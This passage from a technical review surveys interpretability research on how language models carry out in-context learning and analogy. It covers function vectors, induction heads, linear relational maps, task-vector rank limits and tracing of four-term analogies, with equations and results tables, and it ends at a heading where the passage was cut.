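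Results in larger models are mixed. In the largest Llama 2, the composed vector for the last capital scored 94%, slightly above the direct one. In the 13-billion-parameter version it scored 37%, about half the direct vector's score. French translation failed in both models. Choosing a word from a list and transforming it may be partly separate operations in these models, as Todd and colleagues suggest, but adding function vectors is not reliable enough to be a general way of composing tasks.

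### How several examples make one vector

A prompt usually has several examples, and the model forms one vector from them. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea for function vectors in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, mainly on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They let the last position attend only to the query and one example at a time, and recorded the resulting function vector. A weighted sum of these single-example vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Injecting the sum also recovered most of the full vector's effect.

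In ordinary prompts, the function-vector heads attend more to recent examples. Wang and colleagues also built prompts in which two thirds of the examples fitted more than one task, as "A → A" fits both "copy" and "capitalise". In these prompts, the heads attended more to the examples that showed which task it was. They did so even when the researchers stopped the examples from exchanging information, and more strongly when the researchers allowed it. The model therefore does part of the inference, comparing what the examples have in common, before the function-vector heads collect the result.

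Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied two families of rules in three Pythia models and found that some candidate heads, called "writers", support the right answer, while others, called "cancellers", suppress it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings. The same head can support the right answer in one task and suppress it in another, so a head with a small average effect across tasks may have large effects that offset each other.

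### Function-vector heads against induction heads

Function vectors offer a competing explanation to the older view that induction heads explain in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head an induction score, based on its attention on repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, which is its average indirect effect. They used 26 of the 37 tasks from Todd and colleagues to score the heads. They evaluated on the other 11 and eight new ones, so none of the 19 test tasks had been used to choose the heads.

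In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores are still related, because a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranks similarly high by function-vector score. Todd and colleagues also found that three of their ten function-vector heads in GPT-J behaved partly like induction heads.

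This correlation complicates ablation, because removing the top induction heads also removes some strong function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt did this, accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, which seemed to support the older view. They then repeated the ablations, skipping any induction head in the top 2% by function-vector score and any function-vector head in the top 2% by induction score. As mentioned earlier, removing the remaining induction heads mattered little more than removing random ones. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. The gap between the two types grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

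The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Researchers select these heads for raising the probability of the right answer in tasks with examples, which is nearly what the final test measures, whereas they select induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens. A high function-vector score therefore identifies heads that matter but doesn't fully explain what they compute. Some of these heads overlap with the symbolic induction heads that Yang and colleagues found for ABA rules. But the selection method can't explain why removing pure induction heads did so little harm.

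The older view also held that induction heads have to form before other in-context learning can. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a finished model can't test this, because it shows only what the model depends on at that stage. Yin and Steinhardt so examined the seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, which then declined, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

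Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction may be an early mechanism that is replaced once a head learns a more effective one. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, so that their induction scores fall as they perform more functions. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first explanation because heads with little induction behaviour are important for the tasks, but some function-vector heads never show much induction. Accuracy also began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, so something other than function-vector heads must account for the early gains.

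Şahin and colleagues trained a model, HAPAX, with little incentive to copy, and it is a better test of the first conjecture. HAPAX still developed function-vector heads, which remained important for tasks that copying can't solve. It also began to learn those tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model. Its few remaining induction heads may have helped, but a strong induction stage does not seem to be necessary.

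Induction heads therefore remain a good explanation of how models continue repeated text. For tasks such as giving a word's antonym, the evidence now suggests that models with more than 1 billion parameters rely more on function vector heads, which convey the task.

### Off-by-one addition

The tasks so far are familiar ones, and models saw countless antonyms and capitals in training. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, chose a task that contradicts what models have learned:

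> 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=

The examples add one to every sum, so the answer is 7, although 6 is far more familiar. All six models tested could follow this rule to some extent, and they improved with more examples. Llama-3-8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples. The correct answer never appeared among the examples in this test, so the models could not have copied it.

To find the circuit, Ye and colleagues used path patching on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Ordinary patching lets a changed activation affect everything after it, while path patching confines the change to one route, such as from a particular head to the value input of another. They replaced activations from the off-by-one prompt with those from a normal one ("1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=") and looked for routes that turned the answer back from 7 to 6. They propose that the circuit works as follows:

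- At the "=" in "1+1=", the model has already prepared the usual answer, 2. The next token is 3 instead. Previous-token heads at "3" attend back to the "=" and register the mismatch.
- At the final "=", function-induction heads attend to the earlier answers, 3 and 5, collect the information about the mismatch, and write "+1" to the residual stream.
- Consolidation heads in the last two layers help settle the output. Their role is unclear, and their combined effect actually favours 6.

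The first two groups are connected like the heads of an ordinary induction circuit, but these heads retrieve the difference between the token the model predicted and the one that appeared, rather than a token itself. Logit lens readings for the normal and off-by-one prompts begin to diverge clearly only after layer 25 of 42, which supports the idea that the model does the ordinary sum first and adjusts it later.

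With 16 examples, Gemma solved 86% of the problems. When Ye and colleagues disabled six function-induction heads, Gemma solved none and gave the ordinary sum every time. Disabling six random heads made little difference. They also added the function-induction heads' outputs to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model normally answers 3. One head promoted $x+1$, another suppressed $x$, and another promoted all digits greater than $x$. Together, nine heads produced "+1", so this function too is a sum of partial contributions.

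Ye and colleagues report that function-induction heads are distinct from function-vector heads. In Llama 2, the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads are all before layer 20. But that version of Llama 2 solves only 6% of single-digit off-by-one problems, and its heads together produce something closer to "+2". The comparison would be more convincing in a model that can do the task. The circuit is also incomplete, since it accounts for 78.4% of the full model's preference for the off-by-one answer, or 89% with six more heads.

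Disabling the same six heads also impaired Gemma on other tasks that involve a shift: adding two to each sum, moving each letter two places along the alphabet, and giving the letter after the correct one in multiple-choice questions. What these heads convey is therefore not tied to particular sums, or even to numbers. But moving one step along a known sequence is a familiar operation, and the model may have learned from the examples only to apply it in an unusual place.

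Addition in base 8 shows how limited this can be. In base 8, 25+16 is 43 instead of 41, but 60+16 is 76, just as in base 10, so the model must adjust the ordinary sum only when the digits carry over. With 32 examples, Gemma left the sum alone in 93% of the cases that needed no adjustment. For the two kinds of problem that needed one, it made the right adjustment only 16% and 14% of the time.

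## Applying a relation: vector addition and linear maps

A function vector can make a model give opposites, but it doesn't explain how later layers turn "clean" into "dirty". The simplest proposal, which predates transformers, is that they add a vector to the one for "clean". *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gave each word a single vector, learned from text, and showed that "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" gives "Rome". If the difference between the vectors for a capital and its country is about the same for every country, adding that difference to a country's vector applies the relation.

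### The additive update

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a similar step in GPT-2 Medium, a small 24-layer model. They gave it one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. Through the logit lens, the top word at the final position was "Poland" for several layers and became "Warsaw" at layer 19. The MLP in that layer caused this change by adding its output, $o_{\text{city}}$, to the residual stream.

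To test whether this output would work elsewhere, they saved it and ran the model on "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which leads the model to predict "China" and contains nothing about capitals. When they replaced the MLP outputs in the last six layers with the saved vector, the top prediction became "Beijing".

Across many countries, the correct capital ranked first in 21.3% of cases, and its average rank improved from about 10th to 3rd. With vectors found in the same way, the capitalised form of a word ranked first 53.5% of the time, but the past tense of a verb did so only 7.8% of the time. The capital-city vector often had no real effect, and sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. In GPT-J, only the capitalisation vector worked well.

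Merullo and colleagues describe the update as content-independent, and the same vector does serve for Poland and China. But the answer still depends on what the model knows about each country. If we ignore normalisation and the remaining attention layers, the logits after the update are

$$W_U(h + o_{\text{city}}) = W_U h + W_U\, o_{\text{city}}$$

The second term is the same for every country, so it can't be what makes "Beijing" score higher than "Warsaw" specifically for China. Instead, $h$, the state that represents "China", must already raise the score of "Beijing" more than those of other capitals. A learned association supplies the particular answer, as may also happen with the function vector for capitals.

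Adding the same vector to two different inputs also always gives two different results. Adding $v$ could therefore turn both "Argentina" and "Mexico" into exactly "Spanish" only if the two countries had identical vectors. Addition could still give the right answer for both, since the model only needs "Spanish" to score highest. But Merullo and colleagues found no sign of the mechanism for official languages, nationalities or kinds of animal, where several inputs can share an answer. It was also mostly absent for noun plurals, even though each noun has its own plural.

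The mechanism seems to be used more for recall than for copying. In a task about coloured objects, removing 24 MLP layers from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, reduced accuracy to 1% when the model had to capitalise a colour from the prompt. Accuracy fell far less when the model could copy the colour unchanged. This kind of MLP update therefore probably doesn't explain how a model completes an ABA pattern, where the answer is already in the prompt.

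### A matrix for each relation

A more flexible proposal is that a relation acts as a linear map, which multiplies the item's vector by a matrix before adding anything. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on statements such as "Miles Davis plays the", which GPT-J completes with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the residual stream at the last token of "Miles Davis" after a middle layer, and let $F(s)$ be the final vector from which the model reads off "trumpet". Everything the model does in between is nonlinear, but perhaps a linear relational embedding (LRE) comes close:

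$$F(s) \approx \mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

To find $W_r$, they averaged the Jacobian of $F$ over eight examples of the relation. The Jacobian is a matrix that shows how much each number in the output changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. The vector $b_r$ is the average of $F(s_i) - J_i s_i$ over the same examples, where $J_i$ is the Jacobian for example $i$. The constant $\beta$, usually above 1, corrects for the Jacobian's tendency to understate how much the output changes. If $\beta W_r$ leaves $s$ unchanged, the formula reduces to adding $b_r$ to $s$.

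They tested 47 relations, covering more than 10,000 facts, and counted how often the map's top token matched the model's own. For 48% of the relations, the map reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. Adding a vector without the matrix did clearly worse. No linear method worked well for some relations. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear map matched more than 6% of its answers.

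The map also works in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues took the final vector $o'$ for a guitarist and changed $s$ by

$$\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$$

with an approximate inverse of $W_r$. For the relations they examined in detail, this worked about as well as substituting the guitarist's entire representation. Across relations, success at such edits correlated at 0.84 with how well the map predicted the model's answers, when they tuned the maps for editing. The map therefore captures something the model uses.

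Different relations may need different parts of the formula. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that in GPT-J and Llama-7B, the matrix without $b_r$ works nearly as well as the full formula for relations between word forms. This is consistent with the lack of an additive pattern for plurals in GPT-2 Medium, though the models differ.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, give a reason to doubt that a linear map represents the relation itself, even though a matrix, which treats different subjects differently, looks more like such a representation than an added vector does. In OLMo-3-7B, the linear map agreed with the model 87.5% of the time for capital cities and 7.5% for people's fathers. To test whether they could predict such differences without information about the relation,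 they computed an average Jacobian for each type of entity, such as countries, from the neutral prompt "{} is known for". They then applied it to each entity and recorded how highly the model's eventual answer ranked. Over 28 relations, this score correlated at 0.74 with the success of the linear map. The correlation held when they controlled for how common the answer tokens were and how many subjects shared an answer.

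The map for "capital of" thus seems to work well largely because a country's representation already makes its capital prominent. Some other maps succeed because the possible answers vary little. The map for a person's university did better than the score predicted, but the model's first answer token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ using the same subjects they scored, so the success rates are somewhat optimistic.

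In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used a different probe and found that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation. They consider the Jacobian approximation crude. The 48% figure is therefore better read as a result for particular models and prompts than as the share of relations that language models store linearly.

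### What one vector cannot express

Some mappings cause trouble for a single vector even when every input has exactly one answer. Here the task is to swap the case of each letter:

> a → A, B → b, c → C, D →

Adding the same vector $v$ can't turn "a" into "A" and also turn "A" into "a". Adding it twice would have to change nothing, so $2v = 0$, which means $v = 0$ and adding it once changes nothing either. If "a" is the vector (1, 0) and "A" is (0, 1), a matrix that exchanges the two coordinates performs the swap in both directions.

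This doesn't settle the matter for task vectors, because later layers could in principle read "swap the case" from a vector and carry it out. But *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* offers an argument that they would still fail. If a task vector is a blend of the examples, as the paper conjectures, then injecting it should work like giving a single example. In a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax, $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and answers $y_i$ lead to a prediction of the form

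$$\hat{y} = W'x, \qquad W' \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^{\top}$$

so each example contributes its own term to the matrix. A task vector blends the inputs into one vector $\bar{x}$ and the answers into one vector $\bar{y}$, which leaves only

$$W' \propto \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^{\top}$$

This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of $\bar{y}$. If the matrix turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$, both must be multiples of $\bar{y}$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Turning $y$ back into $x$ then requires $c^2 = 1$. A rank-one matrix can therefore copy an item ($y = x$) or reverse its sign ($y = -x$), but it can't perform any other swap.

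Dong and colleagues, who wrote the paper, tested this prediction on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt:

| Task | Examples, one direction | Task vector, one direction | Examples, both directions | Task vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| Copying letters | – | – | 100% | 98% |
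| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |

In the letter task, the vector usually led to the right letter but not reliably to the right case. Copying and antonyms did much better, which the paper explains by treating them as the maps $y = x$ and $y = -x$. The antonym result could also arise because "opposite" is a single familiar relation that already works in both directions, whereas models are rarely asked to translate each word into whichever language it isn't in. The proof covers only the simplified transformer, and real models have nonlinear layers after the point of injection. The French result is also weaker evidence, because the model reached only 54% even when given the examples themselves.

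If using a single task vector limits accuracy, using several should help. Dong and colleagues put a different task vector at each arrow in prompts with one to four examples. On the two-way tasks, this raised Llama-13B's accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points over the ordinary method, for instance from 70.4% to 72.5% with four examples. These gains are weak evidence for the theory.

Later work finds further limits on fixed task vectors. *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (2026) proves a rank limit on two-way linguistic tasks for fixed task representations, even trained ones. It concludes that such representations can replace examples of a rule but not particular pairings. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that the vector has to depend on the query, because a constant vector can't capture how the effect of the examples varies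 between queries. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that a model must represent new tasks outside the span of the known task vectors if learning those tasks requires predictions that vary in more dimensions than that span has. For many familiar tasks, one fixed vector can convey the task, but these results make it implausible that a model represents every relation it can infer this way.

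### Learning an analogy between two domains

The capital-city vector works only where a country's representation already favours its capital. In many analogies, no such association exists. Matching the sun with the nucleus of an atom requires noticing that each has the same place in its own system. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how a transformer could learn to do this in an artificial world.

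The world has 20 entities, split into two domains of ten. In the first domain, every ordered pair of entities gets a relation label, drawn at random from 10,000. The second domain copies these labels onto its own entities. If e1 stands in relation r17 to e2, then e1's counterpart stands in r17 to e2's counterpart. The model trains on three types of fact, each a short string of tokens whose last token it must predict:

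- Atomic facts state one relation, as in "e1 r17 e2".
- Compositional facts chain two relations. If e1 has relation r17 to e2, and e2 has r52 to e3, then "e1 r17 r52" leads to e3.
- Analogical facts link an entity to its counterpart through a mapping token, $f$, as in "e1 f e1′". Minegishi and colleagues call it a functor, a term from mathematics for a mapping that preserves relations.

The test set contains a held-out 10% of the compositional facts and 10% of the analogical ones. To get a held-out analogy right, the model must identify the entity in the second domain that has the same relations as the query entity has in the first. These definitions give only ten analogical facts, so the default test set contains one per run, but the model also learned such analogies in versions with 100 entities.

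The model was a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It first memorised the training facts, then learned to compose relations in new combinations, and later solved new analogies. Composition and analogy seem to be largely separate abilities, because holding out more compositional facts had little effect on analogies, and vice versa.

To find out what changed inside the model, Minegishi and colleagues measured how close counterparts were. The measure is the Dirichlet energy of the entities' embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to their tokens:

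$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if entities $i$ and $j$ are counterparts and 0 otherwise. If e1 is at (0, 0) and its counterpart is at (3, 4), the pair contributes 25 each time it appears in the sum. If training moves the counterpart to (0, 1), the contribution falls to 1. In the experiment, the energy fell substantially before the model began to solve new analogies. A plot of the embeddings showed the two domains taking on matching shapes.

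Low energy alone doesn't give the model a way to get from an entity to its counterpart. The second measure, parallelism, addresses this:

$$\cos(u_t - h_s,\; h_f)$$

where $h_s$ is the source entity's embedding, $h_f$ the mapping token's embedding and $u_t$ the target's vector in the unembedding matrix. The measure is 1 if the step from source to target points in exactly the same direction as $h_f$. It rose together with accuracy, on held-out analogies as well as trained ones. Attention from the mapping token to the source entity rose slightly earlier.

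These measurements suggest that attention brings the source entity's vector to the position of the mapping token, where the residual stream adds the two:

$$\text{target} \approx \text{source} + \text{mapping vector}$$

Copied relations could produce such a geometry if the model also applies ordinary relations by addition. Then e1 + r17 ≈ e2, and for the counterparts, e1′ + r17 ≈ e2′. Subtracting the first from the second gives e1′ − e1 ≈ e2′ − e2, so every entity is separated from its counterpart by roughly the same offset. The model can learn that offset from the pairs it has seen and apply it to a pair it hasn't.

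### When the analogy fails to appear

Analogy was much more fragile than composition. With 100 relation labels, the model never learned it. With 1,000, it learned the analogies and then lost them as the Dirichlet energy rose again. Minegishi and colleagues point out that varied relations help distinguish one entity's role from another's. The additive picture suggests a further reason, which is that when pairs share a label, one vector has to produce several unrelated steps. With 100 labels for 90 ordered pairs, more than half of the pairs share a label with another pair in the same domain. With 10,000 labels, fewer than 1% do.

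Weight decay is a training setting that continually shrinks the weights. Values of 0.01 and 0.1 made analogy appear earlier than no decay did, but a value of 1 prevented it while leaving composition intact. Larger models were steadily better at composition, but not at analogy. Models with vectors of length 64 almost never learned analogy, lengths of 128 and 256 worked best, and 512 made learning harder. Deeper models also did worse at first, but a better learning rate fixed this, so depth itself was not the problem.

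Analogy also failed when too many relations were missing from a domain, and accuracy fell as the researchers replaced more of the copied labels with random ones. These are serious limits, because real domains seldom match perfectly. The explicit mapping token is another simplification. Without it, the model could still learn to complete matching groups of entities, but its accuracy levelled off at a lower value.

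### The same pattern in Gemma 2

Minegishi and colleagues then gave the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 a prompt with the same structure. In the first domain, relation a leads from e1 to e2 and relation b leads from e1 to e3. In the second, a leads from e6 to e4 and b leads from e6 to e7. The prompt then pairs e1 with e6 and begins to pair e3 with another entity, but stops after the "e" of that entity's name. The next token should be 7, because relation b leads to e3 in one domain and to e7 in the other. The 2-billion-parameter model assigned 7 a probability of 74%. The researchers measured the Dirichlet energy across layers this time, rather than over training. In both models the energy fell in the later layers, and the logit lens showed the probability of "7" rising at about the same point. With more entities, the rise came later in the network. The researchers found similar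 patterns in Llama models, and in Gemma 2 on a set of 868 analogy questions in ordinary language.

The result depends heavily on format. When the researchers removed the brackets and the letter "e", leaving "1a2, 1b3. 6a4, 6b7. 1~6, 3~", the probability of 7 dropped to 9%, and the model preferred 6. If Gemma had a general procedure for matching relational roles, it evidently couldn't apply it to every notation. The energy measure includes only the distances between counterparts, so it would also fall if all the entities drew closer together. Plots for the smaller Gemma model show counterparts lining up in later layers, but they can't show that the model uses this alignment to answer.

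Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational and call for stronger tests, such as activation patching. This limitation matters most for Gemma 2, where the similarity to the small model is that two curves change at about the same depth. By contrast, Merullo and colleagues changed the model's answer by inserting a vector, although the insertion often failed to produce the right answer.

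### How shared properties lead to a further one

Another type of analogy starts from a shared property. Chairs and sofas are both for resting, and a sofa is furniture, so a chair is probably furniture too. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) proved when a very simple transformer will draw such conclusions from facts it learned in training.

The model has one attention layer, a value matrix $V$ and a linear output layer. At the start, the vectors for "chair" and "sofa" are orthogonal, so the model doesn't represent them as similar. Training on "chair: resting" and "sofa: resting" pushes $V$ to map both to nearly the same internal vector, because both must lead to the same answer. The output layer then learns "sofa: furniture" from that shared vector, so "chair" produces "furniture" as well. The proof covers training on the shared properties first, and training on all the facts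 together if the facts about shared properties are frequent enough.

The opposite order fails. If the model first learns "chair: resting" and "sofa: furniture", its internal vectors for chair and sofa stay nearly orthogonal. It can later learn "sofa: resting" as a separate fact without inferring that a chair is furniture. This failure follows partly from the proof's assumption that $V$ stays fixed in the second phase. But order mattered just as much when Xu and colleagues trained all of GPT-2 on artificial facts of this form. GPT-2 drew the right conclusion 100% of the time after joint training or when it learned the shared properties first, and 0.7% of the time in the opposite order.

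The same theory covers chains of facts. To get from "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" to "A leads to C", the simple model must have similar internal vectors for B as an answer and B as a question. Training on "B leads to B" makes them similar. GPT-2 completed 99.7% of such chains with these extra facts and none without them. Minegishi and colleagues' small model learned to combine facts without them, but it was trained on many completed chains, whereas GPT-2 here was trained only on the separate links.

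In this account, resemblance between items comes from what the model learned about those items. This is a form of generalisation, since nobody told the model that a chair is furniture, but it doesn't work for a word whose properties the model never learned. It is therefore closer to a concept of "chair" enriched by training than to a rule that works for any word.

Xu and colleagues also trained pretrained models further on everyday facts such as those about chairs and sofas, and measured how often they drew the right conclusion:

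| Model | All facts together | Shared properties first | Shared properties completed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B) | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 84% | 75% | 34% |

Pretrained models presumably already know that a chair is furniture, so the differences between the columns are more informative than the percentages themselves. Completing the shared properties last gave the worst result in all three models, as the theory predicts. The internal evidence is less clear for Qwen 3, the largest model. The overall similarity between its representations of entities varied little with training order, and the expected pattern appeared only when the researchers restricted the comparison to the top 20% of MLP activations.

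## Four-term and story analogies traced through the layers

A four-term analogy gives the model only one example of a relation:

> Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to

A model could answer "George Orwell" by finding the relation "author of" in the first pair and applying it to *1984*, or it could ignore the first pair and rely on the association between a famous book and its author. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) traced analogies like this one through Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and compared the cases each model got right with those it got wrong.

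### Which analogies can test for a relation

Lee and colleagues built 50,000 analogies from pairs in a knowledge base, leaving out relations that allow several answers or change over time, such as "head of state". They then applied two filters for each model.

The knowledge filter kept an analogy only if the model could complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is". Without this filter, a wrong answer might only mean that the model didn't know who wrote 1984.

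The shortcut filter removed an analogy if the model still answered "George Orwell" to "1984 is to" alone, or to "Persuasion is to as 1984 is to", which omits Jane Austen. The model can then retrieve the answer from a familiar association, so a correct answer is not evidence that it used the relation. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) had used a similar filter for two-step questions. It dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is".

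Between 1,733 and 2,600 analogies remained per model, and the models solved 43 to 57% of them. Lee and colleagues sampled 500 successes and 500 failures for each model.

Even so, some retrieval can get past the shortcut filter. After "1984 is to", a model might slightly prefer "dystopia" to "George Orwell". It could then use "Jane Austen" only as a cue that the answer is a person and reach "George Orwell" by association, much as a function vector for capitals works partly by favouring the right kind of word. A stricter test would also pair Persuasion with its heroine, Anne Elliot. The answer for 1984 should then change from "George Orwell" to "Winston Smith", even though both are people.

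### Blocking attention, one position at a time

Attention knockout tests whether information passes directly from one position to another. To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$, one adds a mask $M$ to the attention scores:

$$\alpha_{ri} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_r \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ri}\right), \qquad M_{rc} = -\infty$$

The attention weight on $c$ becomes zero, while every other position stays available. The intervention covers all heads in several neighbouring layers, because the same information may pass through more than one of them.

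In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied the method to prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Stopping the last position from attending to the subject reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45%, with the effect occurring at earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last position before the details of the subject do.

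In the analogies, Lee and colleagues stopped the final "to" from attending to each earlier item, using windows of one fifth of the layers:

- Blocking "Persuasion" had little effect.
- Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" clearly reduced accuracy, mainly in the middle and upper layers. "Jane Austen" mattered slightly earlier than "1984".
- Blocking "as" often changed the output when the model had been wrong, especially in the early and middle layers.

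Knockout blocks only the direct route from "Persuasion" to the final position, so the model may still use the title. The position of "Jane Austen" can attend back to "Persuasion" and collect information from it, which the final position then picks up from "Jane Austen". For failures, the researchers counted any change in the output, including a change to another wrong answer, so the result for "as" shows that the word influences these answers, but not that it causes the errors.

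### Decoding attributes and relations

To find out what these positions contain, Lee and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*. It uses a model's ability to write text to describe an internal state. First, one runs the model on the analogy and saves the residual stream at "Jane Austen" after some layer $\ell$. Then one runs it on an unrelated prompt, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor, x". At "x", one overwrites the state after layer $\ell^*$ with the saved one, and lets the model continue:

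$$\bar{h}^{\,\ell^*}_{x} \leftarrow h^{\ell}_{\text{Austen}}$$

If the model writes "English novelist" when given the saved state, that state contained enough information to identify Austen. The logit lens is a special case of Patchscopes in which the saved state goes straight into the last layer. Patchscopes often works at earlier layers. For example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded a model's states at successive layers as it processed "Alexander the Great", and got first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

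The second prompt doesn't include the analogy, so the saved state is the only source of information about it. But the later layers can add information from their own weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the description may include details the saved state didn't contain.

Lee and colleagues counted attributes as present if the description mentioned at least one entity related to Jane Austen according to Wikipedia. To test for relations, they gave the model examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", followed by "Persuasion is to x", and checked whether it wrote "author of". For the state at "1984", the prompt ended with "x is to George Orwell".

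Attributes remained decodable up to the middle and upper layers whether or not the model solved the analogy, but the relation was decodable much less often when the model failed. Lee and colleagues conclude that failures reflect missing relational information rather than poor representations of the individual items.

Some of the successful decoding has a simpler explanation. The relation prompt names the other member of the pair, so a model that recognises Jane Austen from the patched state can work out "author of" from her name and the title. In one published example, "The Sign of Four is to x" produced "Arthur Conan: author of", so the state evidently supplied the name. This explanation doesn't directly account for the gap between successes and failures, since attributes are present in both. But the test for attributes is lenient, requiring only one related entity, and the two samples may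 also differ in how many of their relations are hard to put into words.

Failing to decode a relation is also weak evidence that it is absent. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on facts about invented people, then decoded the trained model's states with the original model. Patchscopes recovered none of the facts, although the trained model had learned them. For familiar facts, Llama 3.1 answered 64% of questions from the input text alone, compared with 38% through Patchscopes. Lee and colleagues avoided a mismatch in knowledge by decoding each model's states with the same model, but "missing" here still means only that these prompts did not bring the relation out.

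### Two ways to repair a failed analogy

The repairs provide stronger evidence because they change the model's answers. Lee and colleagues first replaced the opening pair of a failed analogy with a pair from a solved analogy that used the same relation. For example, "Persuasion is to Jane Austen" might become "The Sign of Four is to Arthur Conan Doyle", while "as 1984 is to" stayed the same. They did this for the three relations "author of", "composer of" and "official language of".

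For the analogies that still failed, they copied the state at the second item (here "Arthur Conan Doyle") into the position of "as", trying every combination of source layer and target layer.

| | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed by a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| Remaining errors fixed by patching "as" | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| Errors fixed in total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

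If a new pair corrects the answer, the model could evidently apply the relation to 1984 and had probably failed to extract it from the original pair. Some of these corrections may be due to chance, since any change to a prompt could turn a wrong answer into a right one. Swapping in pairs from other failed analogies would show how many are, but Lee and colleagues don't report this comparison.

The errors that remain after the swap are the best evidence that finding a relation and applying it are separate problems. Because positions never attend to later ones, the internal states at "The Sign of Four", "Arthur Conan Doyle" and "as" are the same whether the prompt continues with Don Quixote or with 1984. If the model solved the analogy for Don Quixote, those states contained enough information to solve it. A failure for 1984 must then arise later, when the model combines what it took from the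 first pair with the new item. Lee and colleagues contrast this with human reasoners, who mainly struggle to find the relation.

The same argument complicates their explanation that the patch works because "as" had failed to pass the relation on, since an identical "as" was good enough for Don Quixote. The patch may instead strengthen a signal that was too weak for 1984. It worked best when the source was in the early to middle layers of the second item and the target was in the early layers of "as", which leaves the model more layers to process the information.

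Biran and colleagues had improved answers to two-step questions in a similar way, by back-patching, which copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position. They argued that the model had completed the first step too late to use the result. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes instead that back-patching helps by making the model more likely to recall the right fact.

The patch also can't show that the relation itself helped. The state at "Arthur Conan Doyle" encodes that Doyle was a writer, which may be enough to favour "George Orwell". Patching in the state at a writer's name from a prompt without a book title would help to separate the effect of the relation from that of the occupation.

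The percentages for the patch come from the most successful pair of layers, out of 1,600 possible pairs in the 40-layer Llama-2-13B. Because that pair was chosen on the same analogies used to compute the score, the patch looks more reliable than it would be on new ones. Biran and colleagues used an even looser criterion, counting an error as fixable if any pair of layers worked for that question, which gave 32 to 66%. Both sets of results show that the models could often reach the right answer, but neither provides a dependable way to correct errors.

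### Matching whole stories

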